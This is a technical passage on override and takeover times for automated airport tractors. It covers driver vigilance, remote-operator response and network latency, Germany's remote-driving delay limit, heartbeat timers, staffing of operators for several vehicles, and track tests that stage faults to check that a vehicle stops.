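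Simulator studies cannot establish how long the very slowest drivers need to take over. Zhang and colleagues point out that accidents may come from events rarer than one in 100,000, such as a driver asleep at the wheel, and decline to recommend a safe time budget from their data.

### How much time to give

Seven seconds became the usual time budget in experiments, but the studies tabulated by Liang and colleagues recommend anything from 5 to 15 seconds. In one of those studies, researchers tested budgets of 3, 7, 11 and 15 seconds and measured mean takeover times of 2.07, 2.98, 3.47 and 3.08 seconds. Beyond a certain point, drivers given more time did not wait longer before their first input, so they had more time left to steer and brake.

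Liang and colleagues call this remainder the takeover buffer:

**time budget = takeover time + takeover buffer**

Across the studies in their table, drivers took an average of 2.65 seconds to take over, and the recommended time budgets left an average of 6.00 seconds after that. Most of the budgeted time was therefore for what drivers did after taking control.

In their review, Liang and colleagues propose that the quality of a takeover follows an inverted U as the time budget grows. Drivers overreact or crash when they have too little time and do better with more, until the request comes so early that it seems like a false alarm and their attention drifts. The curve is qualitative, and Liang and colleagues want experiments to test it. The evidence for its rising side is much stronger. According to Soares and colleagues, one experiment found that the probability of a crash settled near zero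 once the budget exceeded ten seconds. The falling side has more to do with comfort and efficiency, and even there opinions differ, since older drivers in one study preferred 45 seconds to 15.

In the Delft experiment, Liang and colleagues found the best results with buffers of about five to six seconds. Drivers braked less sharply, steered more gently and felt safer. But the budget was always seven seconds, so a six-second buffer meant that the driver had taken over after one second. Quick drivers may have done well because they were more skilful or had an easier situation, and the experiment cannot separate those explanations from the effect of the buffer.

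Liang and colleagues derived an adaptive rule from the drivers' stated preferences. The car predicts how long the driver will need to take over, then adds 6.35 seconds if the prediction is three seconds or less and 5.30 seconds if it is more. The rule matched the preferred budgets with a 13% smaller average error than a fixed seven seconds did. But no driver experienced an adaptive budget, and the total time drops abruptly when the prediction passes three seconds. A driver with a predicted takeover time of 2.9 seconds would get 9.25 seconds in total, while one at 3.1 seconds would get only 8.4.

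The five- or six-second buffer in these experiments gave drivers time to change lanes at motorway speed, so an airport should not copy it. A safety driver who only has to stop a tractor needs a buffer that covers braking, which is *v/(2a)* when the budget assumes constant speed. At 15 km/h, that is 0.8 seconds for a tractor braking at 2.5 m/s² and 2.7 seconds for a loaded train slowing at 0.77 m/s². An adaptive budget also requires a system that can predict when it will need help. If a tractor's sensors miss an aircraft's tail, the system will not request a takeover at all, let alone an early one.

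### When a fast takeover is a poor one

A short takeover time can indicate a dangerous situation or a poorly controlled takeover. People respond fastest when a collision is close, and they may then brake or swerve harder than they need to. Sekadakis and Yannis found that shorter takeover times went with higher accelerations, less steady lane-keeping and a moderate increase in crashes. An urgent situation can produce both a quick reaction and a crash, so this correlation does not mean that reacting quickly causes crashes. Even so, an airport cannot judge an override by its latency alone.

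Researchers use many other measures. Liang and colleagues counted 38 indicators of takeover outcomes and found no agreed standard. The main kinds are below, with their possible uses for an airport vehicle.

| Measure | What it records | Use near an aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum time to collision | Shortest time left before impact if speed and course had stayed the same | Identifies near misses, though a very harsh stop can also score well |
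| Maximum deceleration | Hardest braking during the takeover | Warns of shifting loads and falling passengers |
| Maximum steering angle or sideways acceleration | How sharply the driver swerved | Matters only if the driver steers as well as stops |
| Variation in lane position | How steadily the person drives afterwards | Matters when the driver has to move the vehicle away |
| Crash rate | Share of takeovers that end in a collision | Needs many trials if collisions are rare |
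| Driver's own rating | Perceived risk, workload or satisfaction | Can reveal a confusing control, but depends on memory |

For a vehicle that only has to stop, the distance between its front and the aircraft's path once the vehicle has stopped would be more useful than most of these.

Studies have measured the quality of takeovers much less often than their speed. All 36 studies that Soares and colleagues reviewed reported takeover times, but only eight reported whether drivers crashed. Four of those eight recorded no crashes. In the other four, the crash rate went as high as 60%, depending on the time budget, the distracting task and where drivers were looking. In one study, drivers classed as high-risk from their glance behaviour crashed in 45.0% of cases, against 15.2% for low-risk drivers. Where drivers look before an emergency seems to deserve at least as much attention as their takeover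 time.

### From car drivers to airport safety drivers

A safety driver on an airport tractor has two advantages over most of these volunteers that should shorten her response. She is supposed to watch the whole time, so she has no game or phone to put down. She can also keep a hand beside the stop button, whereas Zhang and colleagues included only studies in which drivers had their hands off the wheel and their feet off the pedals.

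With other conditions equal, the model by Zhang and colleagues predicts a mean takeover time of 1.62 seconds at Level 2, where drivers must monitor the road, and 2.15 seconds at higher levels.

An experiment on a public road produced even shorter times. In *Evaluation of simulated Level 2 hands-free driving in real traffic*, Witt, Raisch and colleagues had 20 people drive a specially equipped BMW hands-free on a highway in Phoenix, Arizona. From the passenger seat, a trained safety driver twice made the car drift suddenly towards the hard shoulder, first with a warning and later without one. The 18 drivers with usable video responded between 0.417 and 1.435 seconds after the drift began, and were faster with the warning. The order of the events probably does not explain this difference, because practice should have helped the drivers on the second drift, which had no warning.

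Those times are close to a best case. The safety driver triggered a drift only when the participant was paying attention, and the researchers did not allow distraction or extreme fatigue. A sideways lurch is also hard to miss because the driver feels it, whereas a tractor driver would feel nothing when an aircraft's tail starts to move slowly off to one side.

Pressing a button demands less of a driver than steering round an obstacle, and one experiment tested a response close to a button press in a vehicle. In *Relationship Between Driver Eyes-Off-Road Interval and Hazard Detection Performance Under Automated Driving* (Glaser, Llaneras and colleagues, 2016), participants worked on visual tasks of various lengths, then viewed a road scene and pressed a hand-held button as soon as they saw a hazard. When the hazard was imminent, the time they had spent looking away made no difference to their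 detection rate or reaction time. Glaser, Llaneras and colleagues concluded that such hazards capture attention automatically when they are in front of the driver and in view. On an apron, this applies to a fuel truck stopped in the lane, but not to an aircraft tail approaching from behind the driver's shoulder.

Participants were about one second faster on their second takeover than on their first. Most experiments had each person do several, so the published mean times may describe a trained safety driver better than a novice. But the volunteers at Delft knew that a takeover request was never more than a minute away. A safety driver may wait weeks for a real one, and by then may respond more like someone doing a first takeover.

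Most of the measured times also come from simulators, where a mistake hurts nobody. Only five of the 129 studies collected by Zhang and colleagues used a real car. In manufacturers' road-test reports, which mostly concern test drivers, the average time is closer to one second than three. The simulator results are probably more reliable for identifying what slows drivers down than for measuring exactly how long they take.

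### Hours of watching

Having a driver watch continuously helps only if she keeps paying attention. Axios' *Smart cars' biggest safety risk?* (2022) describes how people overseeing self-driving cars can become dangerously fatigued because they often have nothing to do. Psychologists call the gradual loss of attention during such work the vigilance decrement.

In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018), Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton asked participants to watch for hazards during a 40-minute simulated automated drive. Their reactions slowed as the drive went on, and by the end they detected 30% fewer hazards than at the start, according to Space Daily's *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving?* (2018). The participants also found the monitoring stressful and demanding. For a safety driver, missed hazards are more serious than slower reactions, because a driver who misses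 a hazard does not override the vehicle.

According to *Underload on the Road*, a review of vigilance in partially automated driving, performance in vigilance tasks falls mostly within the first 15 minutes and then levels off for the next 30 to 90 minutes. A rest break every two hours would therefore come long after most of the decline.

Automation seems to make the loss of vigilance worse. In *Driver Vigilance Decrement is More Severe During Automated Driving than Manual Driving*, Greenlee, Delucia and Newton (2024) reported a steeper decline in automated than in manual driving. Biondi, McDonnell and colleagues found the same on real roads with cars from Tesla, Cadillac, Volvo and Nissan, in *Vigilance Decrement During On-Road Partially Automated Driving Across Four Systems*. However, their participants responded to a separate detection task, and a slow response to that task does not necessarily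 mean the driver would miss a hazard.

Cabrall and colleagues (2016) compared driving experiments with the laboratory research behind the vigilance decrement and found little overlap between the tasks. They also found that simulator and road experiments differed greatly in their instructions and surroundings, and considered the practical meaning of vigilance in real driving unsettled. The later road results make it more credible that vigilance declines in real vehicles, but the size of the decline on an apron is unknown.

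Soares and colleagues describe an experiment in which longer automated drives led to slower reactions and sharper avoidance manoeuvres. The researchers who ran it suggested more frequent takeovers, because driving manually seemed to remove the accumulated fatigue. Airport drives are shorter than long motorway drives, which helps. A tractor covering 1.5 kilometres at 15 km/h arrives after six minutes, and someone then has to uncouple the load. Short spells of manual driving between automated runs might also remove an airport safety driver's fatigue.

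The closest match to her job is in *Exploring the operator experience in automated shuttles* (Ahlström, Weidel and colleagues, 2025), which followed eight professional bus drivers who worked as safety operators after four days' training. They supervised small shuttles that ran at about 13 km/h on a 3.7-kilometre route through a university campus and a suburb in Linköping, Sweden. In one part of the study, the operators wore eye-tracking glasses during the first and last hours of a shift. In the other, the researchers recorded their sleep, sleepiness and stress over two months.

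Operators rated themselves as sleepy in only 1% of shifts, although 27% of shifts followed less than six hours of sleep. In situations where a look was appropriate, they did not look left in 21% of cases, right in 38% or to the rear in 58%. Eight people on one route are too few to give a general rate, and an operator who doesn't glance in a given direction won't necessarily miss a hazard. The missed glances are still a concern near aircraft, because these were rested, experienced professionals and a pushed-back aircraft usually approaches a service road from the side.

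A check for tiredness at the start of a shift would not detect a decline in alertness later on. Ahlström and colleagues describe programmes for test drivers that combine continued education, guidelines for reporting fatigue, real-time alertness checks, extra activities to keep the driver engaged, and adaptive scheduling. They see no quick technical fix for operator vigilance. They also warn that operators may find it harder to stay aware as they gain confidence in the vehicle, so a takeover time measured in the first week of a trial may be too short to represent performance a year later. An airport that wants a realistic figure should repeat the measurement with its own drivers, late in a shift and without notice, using hazards that come from the side as well as from ahead.

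## Experiments with remote operators and data links

An operator who supervises a tractor from a control room lacks the direct view of the apron and the feel of the vehicle's motion that she would have in the cab. Camera video reaches her after a delay, and her commands take time to reach the brakes over a radio link. Engineers can measure both delays to within a few milliseconds. Researchers know much less about how long remote operators take to respond, although that time usually makes up most of the override latency.

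### What each remote method needs from the link

Remote driving demands the most from the data link. *Teleoperating Autonomous Vehicles over Commercial 5G Networks* (Fezeu, Carpenter and colleagues, 2025) cites an industry association's targets of 100 milliseconds (ms) for video to reach the operator and 20 ms for commands to reach the vehicle. Video from one camera needs about 8 megabits per second (Mbps), while commands need 0.3 Mbps. Video is harder to deliver because the vehicle must upload it, and phone companies design their networks mainly for downloads. On the Minneapolis network studied most closely in the paper, downloads averaged 527 Mbps and uploads 78 Mbps.

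Remote instruction needs much less from the data link than remote driving does. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) cites an industry definition in which the operator guides a vehicle that has already entered a minimal risk condition, so a short delay does little harm. *Guiding, not Driving* (2025) describes a touch-screen interface for this guidance, which 14 experienced remote operators tried. An outdated image can still lead an operator to approve a path that a baggage cart has since blocked, so the vehicle should check the path with its own sensors before it moves.

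A remote stop takes only one message, which the operator's desk can safely repeat until the vehicle acknowledges it. But operators who have to spot the danger themselves need video with as little delay as a remote driver's. They can do without it only if someone else raises the alarm, such as a pushback crew calling by radio.

### From the camera to the brakes and back

*End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation* (Provost, Hawlader and colleagues, 2026) breaks down the delay in a parked research car connected to its operator's desk by a commercial 5G network in Luxembourg. The table gives the average time for each stage.

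| Stage | Time |
|---|---|
| Camera captures a frame and passes it to the car's computer | 120 ms* |
| Computer prepares the frame for sending | 39 ms |
| Network carries it to the desk | 15 ms |
| Desk computer processes it | 10.5 ms |
| Monitor shows it | 8 ms |
| *Operator responds* | *not included* |
| Desk reads the movement of the steering wheel | 5 ms |
| Desk processes the command | 10 ms |
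| Network carries it to the car | 10 ms |
| Car processes the command | 10 ms |
| Car's steering wheel starts to move | 270 ms* |

*Estimated by subtracting the other stages from the measured total.

The whole loop took 499 ms. The network accounted for only about 25 ms, while the camera and steering mechanism together took nearly 400 ms. Moving from 4G to 5G shortened the median from 516 ms to 498 ms, so a faster camera would reduce this car's latency far more than a faster network would. For a tractor that only has to stop, the last row would be the brake delay instead.

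*End-to-End Teleoperated Driving Video Transmission Under 6G with AI and Blockchain* includes the human reaction in the total delay, as override latency does:

**override latency = camera-to-screen delay + human response time + command delay**

### Measuring the two machine delays

To measure the camera-to-screen delay, Provost and colleagues put a small lamp in front of the car's camera and a light sensor on the operator's monitor, then timed the gap between the lamp lighting up and the sensor detecting it on the screen. For the command delay, they fixed gyroscopes to the steering wheels at the desk and in the car, and timed the gap between the wheels' first movements. Satellite signals kept the clocks at both ends within about 0.01 ms of each other.

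They also measured the error of their equipment by putting both gyroscopes on the same wheel and the lamp directly against the sensor, which made the true delays practically zero. The equipment still registered an average of 3.5 ms for commands and 0.5 ms for video, which is small enough to ignore here.

The choice of events to time affected the measured delay much more. In *Motion-to-Motion Latency Measurement Framework for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation* (2025), the same team's earlier method gave a median command delay of 931 ms for a stationary vehicle on 5G, about three times the later figure. That method detected movement only when a magnet on the steering wheel passed a fixed sensor, so uneven wheel movement could count as delay.

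An airport could replace the gyroscopes with the stop-button switch and accelerometer described earlier. It should test while the tractor is moving, because a parked vehicle stays connected to the same radio mast. *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025) describes about 250 seconds of remote driving in which the steering lagged behind the command by up to 750 ms. The researchers considered their system safe only below 20 km/h.

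### How quickly remote operators respond

*Quantifying the Remote Driver's Interaction with 5G-Enabled Level 4 Automated Vehicles* (2024), a Newcastle University study, timed remote drivers on a real delivery route. The vehicle was a converted electric terminal tractor hauling goods to a Nissan factory as part of a 40-tonne truck, so it was closer to an airport tractor than most research cars. It drove itself for much of the way. At some points it prompted the remote driver for a "go" or "no go" decision, and at others it stopped and prompted him to drive.

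The drivers watched the automation constantly in one condition and read from a tablet until they were needed in the other. Response time was the interval between receiving authorisation to respond and moving a hand or speaking. It averaged 2.9 seconds for drivers who had been watching and 8.2 seconds for those who had been reading. Reading also added 4.2 seconds to decision time.

Adding the machine delays from Luxembourg gives a rough idea of the whole override.

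| Operator beforehand | Human response | Machine delays | Total | Distance at 15 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watching | 2.9 s | 0.5 s | 3.4 s | 14 m |
| Reading | 8.2 s | 0.5 s | 8.7 s | 36 m |

In the earlier pushback example, the tractor had to start braking within 5.2 seconds. On average, an operator who was already watching the vehicle would meet that limit, but one who had not been watching would not.

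The Newcastle times could be too long or too short for an emergency stop. The truck was stationary when the system requested a remote driver, so the drivers had little reason to hurry, and drivers in cars also respond later when they have more time. But the system alerted the remote drivers, which could make the times too short, because an operator who has to notice an aircraft's tail in one corner of a video picture gets no alert. Mutzenich (2022) studied how long remote operators take to understand an unfamiliar scene and whether extra information helps, in a doctoral thesis that started from the view that they will inevitably understand it less well than someone on board.

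On public roads, safety drivers on board have had to override remote drivers. *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving* (2025) analyses 183 such interventions in Las Vegas, all prompted by the remote driver's performance. It identifies delay and the inability to feel the vehicle as problems for remote drivers. *Learning from Disengagements* (2025) covers 25 remote drivers and 14,292 kilometres, and relates such interventions to the remote drivers' experience. All 25 had first completed a standard training course, which seems a sensible minimum for an airport too.

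### Driving with a constant or changing delay

In *Driving Through the Network*, Trautmannsheimer, Azab and Diermeyer (2026) had 25 people remotely drive a simulated car past hazards such as a rolling box, pedestrians leaving a bus and a faulty railway crossing. Each person drove five times, with different combinations of added delay (0, 100 or 300 ms) and video quality. The average speed in one degraded condition was about 23 km/h, which is typical of an airport service road.

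The extra delay had a modest effect on driving. Participants reversed their steering more often at 300 ms than at 100 ms. Crashes were 2.29 times as frequent, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.69 to 7.55, so it is unclear whether the delay caused more crashes. With 300 ms of added delay and reasonable video, average speed stayed within 2 km/h of the best condition. With the same delay and poor video, Trautmannsheimer and colleagues could not establish that speed stayed within that range. Participants found the worst combination of delay and video quality more mentally demanding than the best.

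Even without added delay, however, the simulator took 413 ms to show the result of a steering movement. The experiment therefore compared total delays of roughly 400, 500 and 700 ms, and doesn't show how much better people drive with a fast link. Its heart measurements are also hard to interpret, because in the statistical model both heart rate and the time between beats rise with delay, although a faster heart rate means less time between beats.

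Older experiments suggest that the task matters as much as the delay. In a 2019 study summarised by Trautmannsheimer and colleagues, Neumeier and others tested delays of 0, 150 and 300 ms. The 150 ms delay did not significantly impair driving. At 300 ms, people drove clearly worse around pylons but often coped in simple or slow situations. Provost and colleagues cite a rule that performance worsens from 100 ms and becomes unacceptable at 500 ms, but it comes from a 2002 paper on multiplayer computer games, so it's weak support for a limit on a 39-tonne baggage train.

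Remote drivers can adapt to a constant delay by learning to steer or brake a little early, but they can't do this if the delay keeps changing. *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (2026) cites earlier research in which remote drivers tolerated small, stable delays better than highly variable ones. The simulator study held each delay constant, and Trautmannsheimer and colleagues want later experiments to include the fluctuations of real mobile networks. Until someone runs these experiments with enough people, results from constant delays probably make remote driving look easier than it is.

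Some researchers replace the human operator with software. In *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency* (2026), a software driver kept a simulated car in its lane, with 30 runs at each of six delay settings. Two of the settings kept the video delay from an earlier setting and lengthened only the command delay, which separates the effects of the two delays. However, late video doesn't confuse software the way it confuses a person.

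Engineers can shorten the video delay by compressing the picture more, but this may slow the operator's reactions. In a 2022 experiment described by Trautmannsheimer and colleagues, strong compression significantly lengthened reaction times. A test that measures only the link's delay would show an improvement even if the operator reacted more slowly.

### The worst moments of a mobile network

An average doesn't show the delay in the few seconds that matter most. Fezeu and colleagues drove repeatedly around central Minneapolis, sending recorded sensor data over public 5G to a server in the same region. *ReDrone5G* (2026) compares public and private 5G for flying drones. Its private network is in Trondheim, Norway. A private network serves one site or company and doesn't share its capacity with the public.

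| Network | What the time covers | Typical | Spread or slow end | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public 4G, parked car | Full loop without the human | Median 516 ms | Middle half spans 65 ms | Provost and colleagues |
| Public 5G, parked car | Full loop without the human | Median 498 ms | Middle half spans 56 ms | Provost and colleagues |
| Public 5G, moving car | Raw video frame crossing the network | Median 73.5 ms | 8.7% over 500 ms | Fezeu and colleagues |
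| Public 5G, moving car | Command to the vehicle | Median 17 ms | 36% over 20 ms | Fezeu and colleagues |
| Private 5G, drone | Video delay | Mean 43 ms | 5% over 51 ms, 1% over 55 ms | *ReDrone5G* |
| Private 5G, drone | Command and reply, both ways | Mean 67.5 ms | 5% over 73 ms, 1% over 76 ms | *ReDrone5G* |

The rows show how much the longest delays can differ. On the private network, the slowest 1% of video delays began only 12 ms above the mean. In Minneapolis, about one raw video frame in 11 took more than half a second. However, the rows report different kinds of delay, so they don't show which network is fastest.

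Compression helped a great deal. With an efficient video format, only 0.49% of frames from the front camera took longer than 100 ms in total. These late frames came in clusters. Spread evenly at 30 frames a second, they would have been about seven seconds apart, and an operator might not have noticed them. While three cameras were streaming, the delay once rose from 0.1 seconds to 4 seconds, and such episodes could last more than 30 seconds. With a 4-second delay, the operator of a tractor moving at 15 km/h would see the view from 17 metres back.

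Many of these spikes occurred when the vehicle's connection passed from one radio mast to another. Frame delay rose by about 86% on average during these handovers. Sometimes the connection returned to the first mast within 15 seconds. Several handovers close together caused much longer delays than a single one.

A private network with few masts might avoid some of this, and the Trondheim figures are encouraging. But *ReDrone5G* doesn't attribute the faster video to private ownership alone, because the two trials also differed in radio conditions, load and network route. Drones also usually have a clearer path to the mast than a tractor between two parked airliners does.

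None of these measurements comes from an airport. Aircraft are large metal obstacles that arrive and leave throughout the day, so a signal map made beside empty stands may be wrong an hour later. An airport would have to drive each route many times, with the stands full and empty, and record the position and length of every gap in the connection. A 99th percentile is not enough, because the remaining 1% of an hour is 36 seconds, which might all come while the tractor is behind the same aircraft.

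### Germany's limit on delay

The Bundesministerium für Verkehr's *Straßenverkehr-Fernlenk-Verordnung* (2025), Germany's ordinance on remote driving, came into force on 1 December 2025 and expires at the end of November 2030. It limits the camera-to-screen delay and the command delay to 0.2 seconds combined. If the link is slower, the desk must warn the driver and show a lower maximum speed:

**lower speed = current speed × 0.2 / measured delay**

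The vehicle then travels as far during the longer delay as it would have in 0.2 seconds at its original speed. With a delay of 0.25 seconds, a vehicle travelling at 10 km/h has to slow to 8 km/h. The system repeats the calculation from the new speed if the delay persists, so a constant 0.25-second delay would gradually bring the vehicle almost to a halt. Remote driving is limited to 80 km/h.

The ordinance measures the delay until the command reaches the actuator, the device that moves the steering or brakes. Measured this way, the delay in the Luxembourg car was about 0.23 seconds, slightly over the 0.2-second limit, but the full loop took half a second. An airport that copies the limit without also testing the brakes could underestimate the delay by more than half.

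The ordinance applies to public roads, but parts of it would suit a service road on an apron. The desk must display the vehicle's stopping distance, including the distance added by the link delay and the driver's reaction. The vehicle's owner must store link delays throughout every remote drive, and fuller data from ten seconds before to ten seconds after events such as a lost connection. Before approving a route, the authority must check places with doubtful radio coverage and test the minimal risk manoeuvre there under real conditions.

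### The heartbeat timer

Under the German ordinance, a vehicle that loses a connection essential for remote driving must detect the loss and reach a minimal risk condition by itself. The ordinance doesn't set a time limit for detecting the loss. Engineers usually have the vehicle monitor a heartbeat, the regular signal from the control room described earlier. The heartbeat might arrive ten times a second, and each valid message restarts a countdown in the vehicle called the heartbeat timer.

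At 15 km/h, a vehicle covers 4.17 metres per second, so it travels 4.17 × 0.5 = 2.1 metres during a 0.5-second timer before the computer requests braking. The table adds the braking distance for a tractor alone, slowing at 2.5 m/s², and for the fully loaded baggage train from the earlier calculations, slowing at 0.77 m/s². The delay in the brakes would add further distance.

| Timer | Distance before the brake request | Total, tractor alone | Total, loaded train |
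|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 s | 0.8 m | 4.3 m | 12.1 m |
| 0.5 s | 2.1 m | 5.6 m | 13.4 m |
| 1 s | 4.2 m | 7.6 m | 15.4 m |
| 2 s | 8.3 m | 11.8 m | 19.6 m |
| 5 s | 20.8 m | 24.3 m | 32.1 m |

A shorter timer always shortens the stop, but it also reacts to harmless interruptions. If 1% of heartbeat messages go missing at random and the control room sends ten a second, a 0.2-second timer would run out after two losses in a row, about 3.6 times an hour. A 0.5-second timer would run out after five losses in a row, about once in 30 years of continuous driving.

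That second figure is far too optimistic because real losses cluster. A handover or a parked aircraft can block many messages in a row, and a four-second gap triggers any timer shorter than four seconds. An airport can choose a sensible timer value only after measuring how often gaps of each length occur on its own routes. Each needless stop may leave a tractor blocking a lane or a fire engine's path until someone releases it.

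Slowing down first can ease the conflict. Suppose the tractor alone brakes from 15 to 7 km/h after 0.5 seconds without a message, and stops completely only if the gap lasts two seconds. It then comes to rest 6.7 metres after the last message, about a metre further than with a simple 0.5-second timer and 5 metres sooner than with a simple two-second timer. A one-second interruption would cause a brief slowdown instead of a blocked lane.

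The timer also has to reject old messages, so each message needs a timestamp. A heartbeat that arrives four seconds late shows that the link still exists, but not that a stop command would get through in time.

A heartbeat signal from the control room tests only the path to the vehicle, but the worst delays in Minneapolis affected video going the other way. The operator's station could include in each heartbeat the capture time of the latest video frame on the screen. The vehicle could then calculate the video's age and slow down or stop if it was too old.

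Even a perfect data link doesn't ensure that the remote driver is watching. Germany requires the control desk to check continuously that the driver is present and attentive. If the driver leaves, the vehicle must enter a minimal risk condition. If the driver's attention lapses, the desk first issues a warning, and the vehicle stops if the driver doesn't react.

### One operator for several vehicles

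Germany does not allow anyone to drive a second vehicle while driving one remotely. This restriction does not apply to remote monitoring, and the savings from driverless vehicles depend partly on how many each person can supervise. *What Is Worse than a Back-Seat Driver?*, a review of research on remote operation, reports that some commercial models assign more than 30 vehicles to one operator. It questions this ratio because divided attention and unreliable links reduce an operator's ability to intervene in time.

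One operator can handle more vehicles if the vehicles can wait for help. A stopped tractor that needs a new route can usually wait a minute. If 20 tractors each need help once every two hours on average, for an average of two minutes at a time, one operator would be busy for a third of the shift. If requests come at random and handling times follow an exponential distribution, as such models usually assume, the average wait is one minute. With a second operator, it falls to about three seconds.

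But vehicles often need help together. A failed radio mast could stop every tractor in one part of the apron at once, and so could heavy rain. If *k* vehicles ask one operator for help at the same moment and each takes *s* minutes, then

**average wait = (k − 1) × s / 2**

**longest wait = (k − 1) × s**

If five tractors each needed two minutes of one operator's time at once, they would wait four minutes on average, and the last would wait eight. With two operators, the longest wait would be four minutes. *How to Staff When Customers Arrive in Batches* (2019) uses a fuller version of this reasoning to calculate how many operators a fleet of driverless taxis needs so that demand exceeds their capacity only 0.1% of the time.

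Remote driving occupies operators for longer. *An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations* (2023) simulated freight trucks and found that six operators for every ten trucks were enough to complete all the tours with almost no queue. With 4.5 operators for every ten, the trucks could still complete more than 95% of the distance, but with average queues of 10 to 15 minutes. Such waits might be tolerable for freight but not for a tractor blocking an aircraft stand.

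When a moving vehicle is in danger, the operator must respond immediately. An operator who looks at four screens in turn, for two seconds each, leaves each screen unwatched for six seconds at a time. The tractor in the pushback example had 5.2 seconds before it needed to brake, so an operator supervising four moving tractors could miss the whole event while following instructions exactly. Supervising more than one or two moving vehicles makes sense only if the vehicles, or cameras along the route, detect hazards and raise the alarm.

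*Introducing ROADS* (Colley, Westhauser and colleagues, 2025) shows how to test remote operation when several vehicles request help at once. Its 23 participants guided up to four automated vehicles at road works using three methods: drawing a path, setting a trajectory and placing waypoints. Every participant used all three, so differences between people did not distort the comparison.

An airport could run a similar test in its own control room, mixing simulated vehicles or recorded video with the real ones. The testers would send one request, then two, three and four together, at unannounced times. In some trials, an aircraft should push back in front of one tractor while the operator is rerouting another. For every vehicle, the testers would record when the operator first looked at it, when he sent a command and whether it went to the right vehicle. The longest wait in each trial matters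 more than the average, because the vehicle that waits longest may be the one in front of an aircraft.

With a button that stops every vehicle at once, no vehicle would have to wait its turn for an operator to stop it, but vehicles would still queue to be restarted. The button would also stop tractors that were in no danger, possibly on a taxiway crossing. The test should therefore include pressing it and timing how long the operators take to get all the vehicles moving again.

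## Track tests: staging faults and checking that the vehicle stops

To find out whether a tractor stops by itself when its link fails or its main computer loses power, testers cause the fault on a closed track, well away from aircraft, and measure what the vehicle does. A control-room drill can't show this because it tests the operators.

### Seven conditions for a successful stop

Testers need to write down what counts as success before the first run. Suppose a tractor pulls the fully loaded baggage train from the earlier calculations at 15 km/h. A painted box on the track represents a crossing that must stay clear. The testers cut the data link, leave the train standing for five minutes and then restore the link.

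| Condition | Limit set beforehand | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vehicle detected the need to stop | Within 0.6 s of the last message | 0.5 s | Pass |
| Braking began in time | Within 1 s of the last message | 0.8 s | Pass |
| The vehicle stopped within the distance and inside its permitted path | 18 m, all wheels in the lane | 15.6 m, all wheels in the lane | Pass |
| The place was acceptable | No part of the train in the box | Last dolly 2 m inside the box | Fail |
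| It stayed stopped | Under 5 cm of movement in five minutes | No movement | Pass |
| It alerted someone | Alarm in the control room within 5 s | 3 s | Pass |
| It restarted only when authorised | No movement until an operator released it | Drove off when the link returned | Fail |

The tractor travels 2.1 of the 15.6 metres before its 0.5-second heartbeat timer runs out, 2.2 during the brake delay and 11.3 while braking. The tractor can't send an alarm over a dead link, so the control room's own equipment has to raise one when the tractor's messages stop.

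A tester who counts only the first three conditions would record this run as a success, but adding the condition on either place or restart would make it a failure. Published definitions of success are often narrow. *Fast and Realistic Automated Scenario Simulations and Reporting* (2025) describes simulated faults in a racing car, and counts one kind of test as a success if the car triggers its emergency procedure and stops without leaving the track. That may be enough for racing, but a test for airport use also needs to check where on the track the vehicle stopped.

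Regulators have had trouble with the same condition. In April 2026, SAE pointed out that draft UN rules for automated driving did not define an "unsafe stop location", so manufacturers would not have to report a vehicle that stopped in one. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, summarises SAE's paper in its entry *ADS* (2026).

The choice of conditions also changes the success rate. Suppose ten runs all meet the first three conditions, but two end with a dolly in the box and another ends with the tractor driving off by itself. The success rate is 100% if only the first three conditions count and 70% if all seven do. A report should give the number of runs that met each condition as well as the share that met all seven.

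Testers should void any run in which the fault never took effect, rather than count it as a pass. They also need runs with no fault, because a tractor that brakes at random would do well in every other test. ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2020), a draft standard for low-speed automated vehicles on set routes, lists "false positive" tests for this purpose.

### Causing a fault on purpose

United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers systems that drive a car within its lane while the driver does something else, allows testers to induce errors artificially. They must also verify that the vehicle really has the fault they intend to test. For an airport tractor, a run could go as follows:

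1. The testers clear the track well beyond the calculated stopping distance. They check a backup stop that doesn't rely on the part they are about to disable.
2. They weigh the train and bring it to a steady speed.
3. The tractor's front breaks a light beam at a painted line. The beam's switch triggers the fault and lights a lamp in view of the camera.
4. The testers confirm from a separate log that the fault took hold.
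5. After the tractor stops, they leave it alone with the fault still present and watch for movement.
6. They remove the fault and check that the tractor stays where it is.
7. An authorised person releases it, and the testers measure its position before it moves.

The testers can cut the link by disconnecting the tractor's antenna, but they should also block each direction separately and delay messages by several seconds without losing any, because each fault can defeat a different safeguard. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) contains a link test for automated valet parking, in which cars park themselves at up to 30 km/h. The testers interrupt the wireless signal while the car is driving and, if necessary, wait until the car treats the interruption as permanent.

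Track tests also need to include a link failure while a remote operator is driving. Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026), in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, describe an automated vehicle that calls an operator to guide it through roadworks outside its operational design domain. If the connection degrades there, the operator can't control the vehicle, and the automated system isn't designed to drive there. They propose allowing remote operation only where the vehicle can still carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre by itself. Testers can check this on a track by cutting the link while the operator is steering round an obstacle.

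Under the Commission's valet parking rules, testers stage sensor faults by covering a sensor in one test and interrupting its data connection in another. A frozen picture is a harder test than either, because data keep arriving at the normal rate and only their content is wrong. Testers can stage this fault by freezing the camera's output and then moving a dummy into the lane.

Testers can cut power to the main computer with a remotely operated relay in its supply cable. The brakes then have to act without any command from the computer. Freezing the software while the power stays on is a separate test, because the vehicle may keep following the last command, which could be to drive at 15 km/h.

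To corrupt the tractor's position, testers can insert a false one between the receiver and the driving computer. They should not jam satellite signals in the open, because aircraft use the same signals. A sudden jump of five metres is easy to detect, since the wheels can't have turned that far, but a drift of 10 centimetres per second is harder. After five seconds the tractor has travelled 21 metres and may be half a metre off its line, while its own log still shows it in the middle of the lane. Only an independent measurement would reveal the error. The valet parking rules let a car continue if a brief positioning error only made it appear to have left its design domain, so testers need to stage short errors as well as lasting ones.

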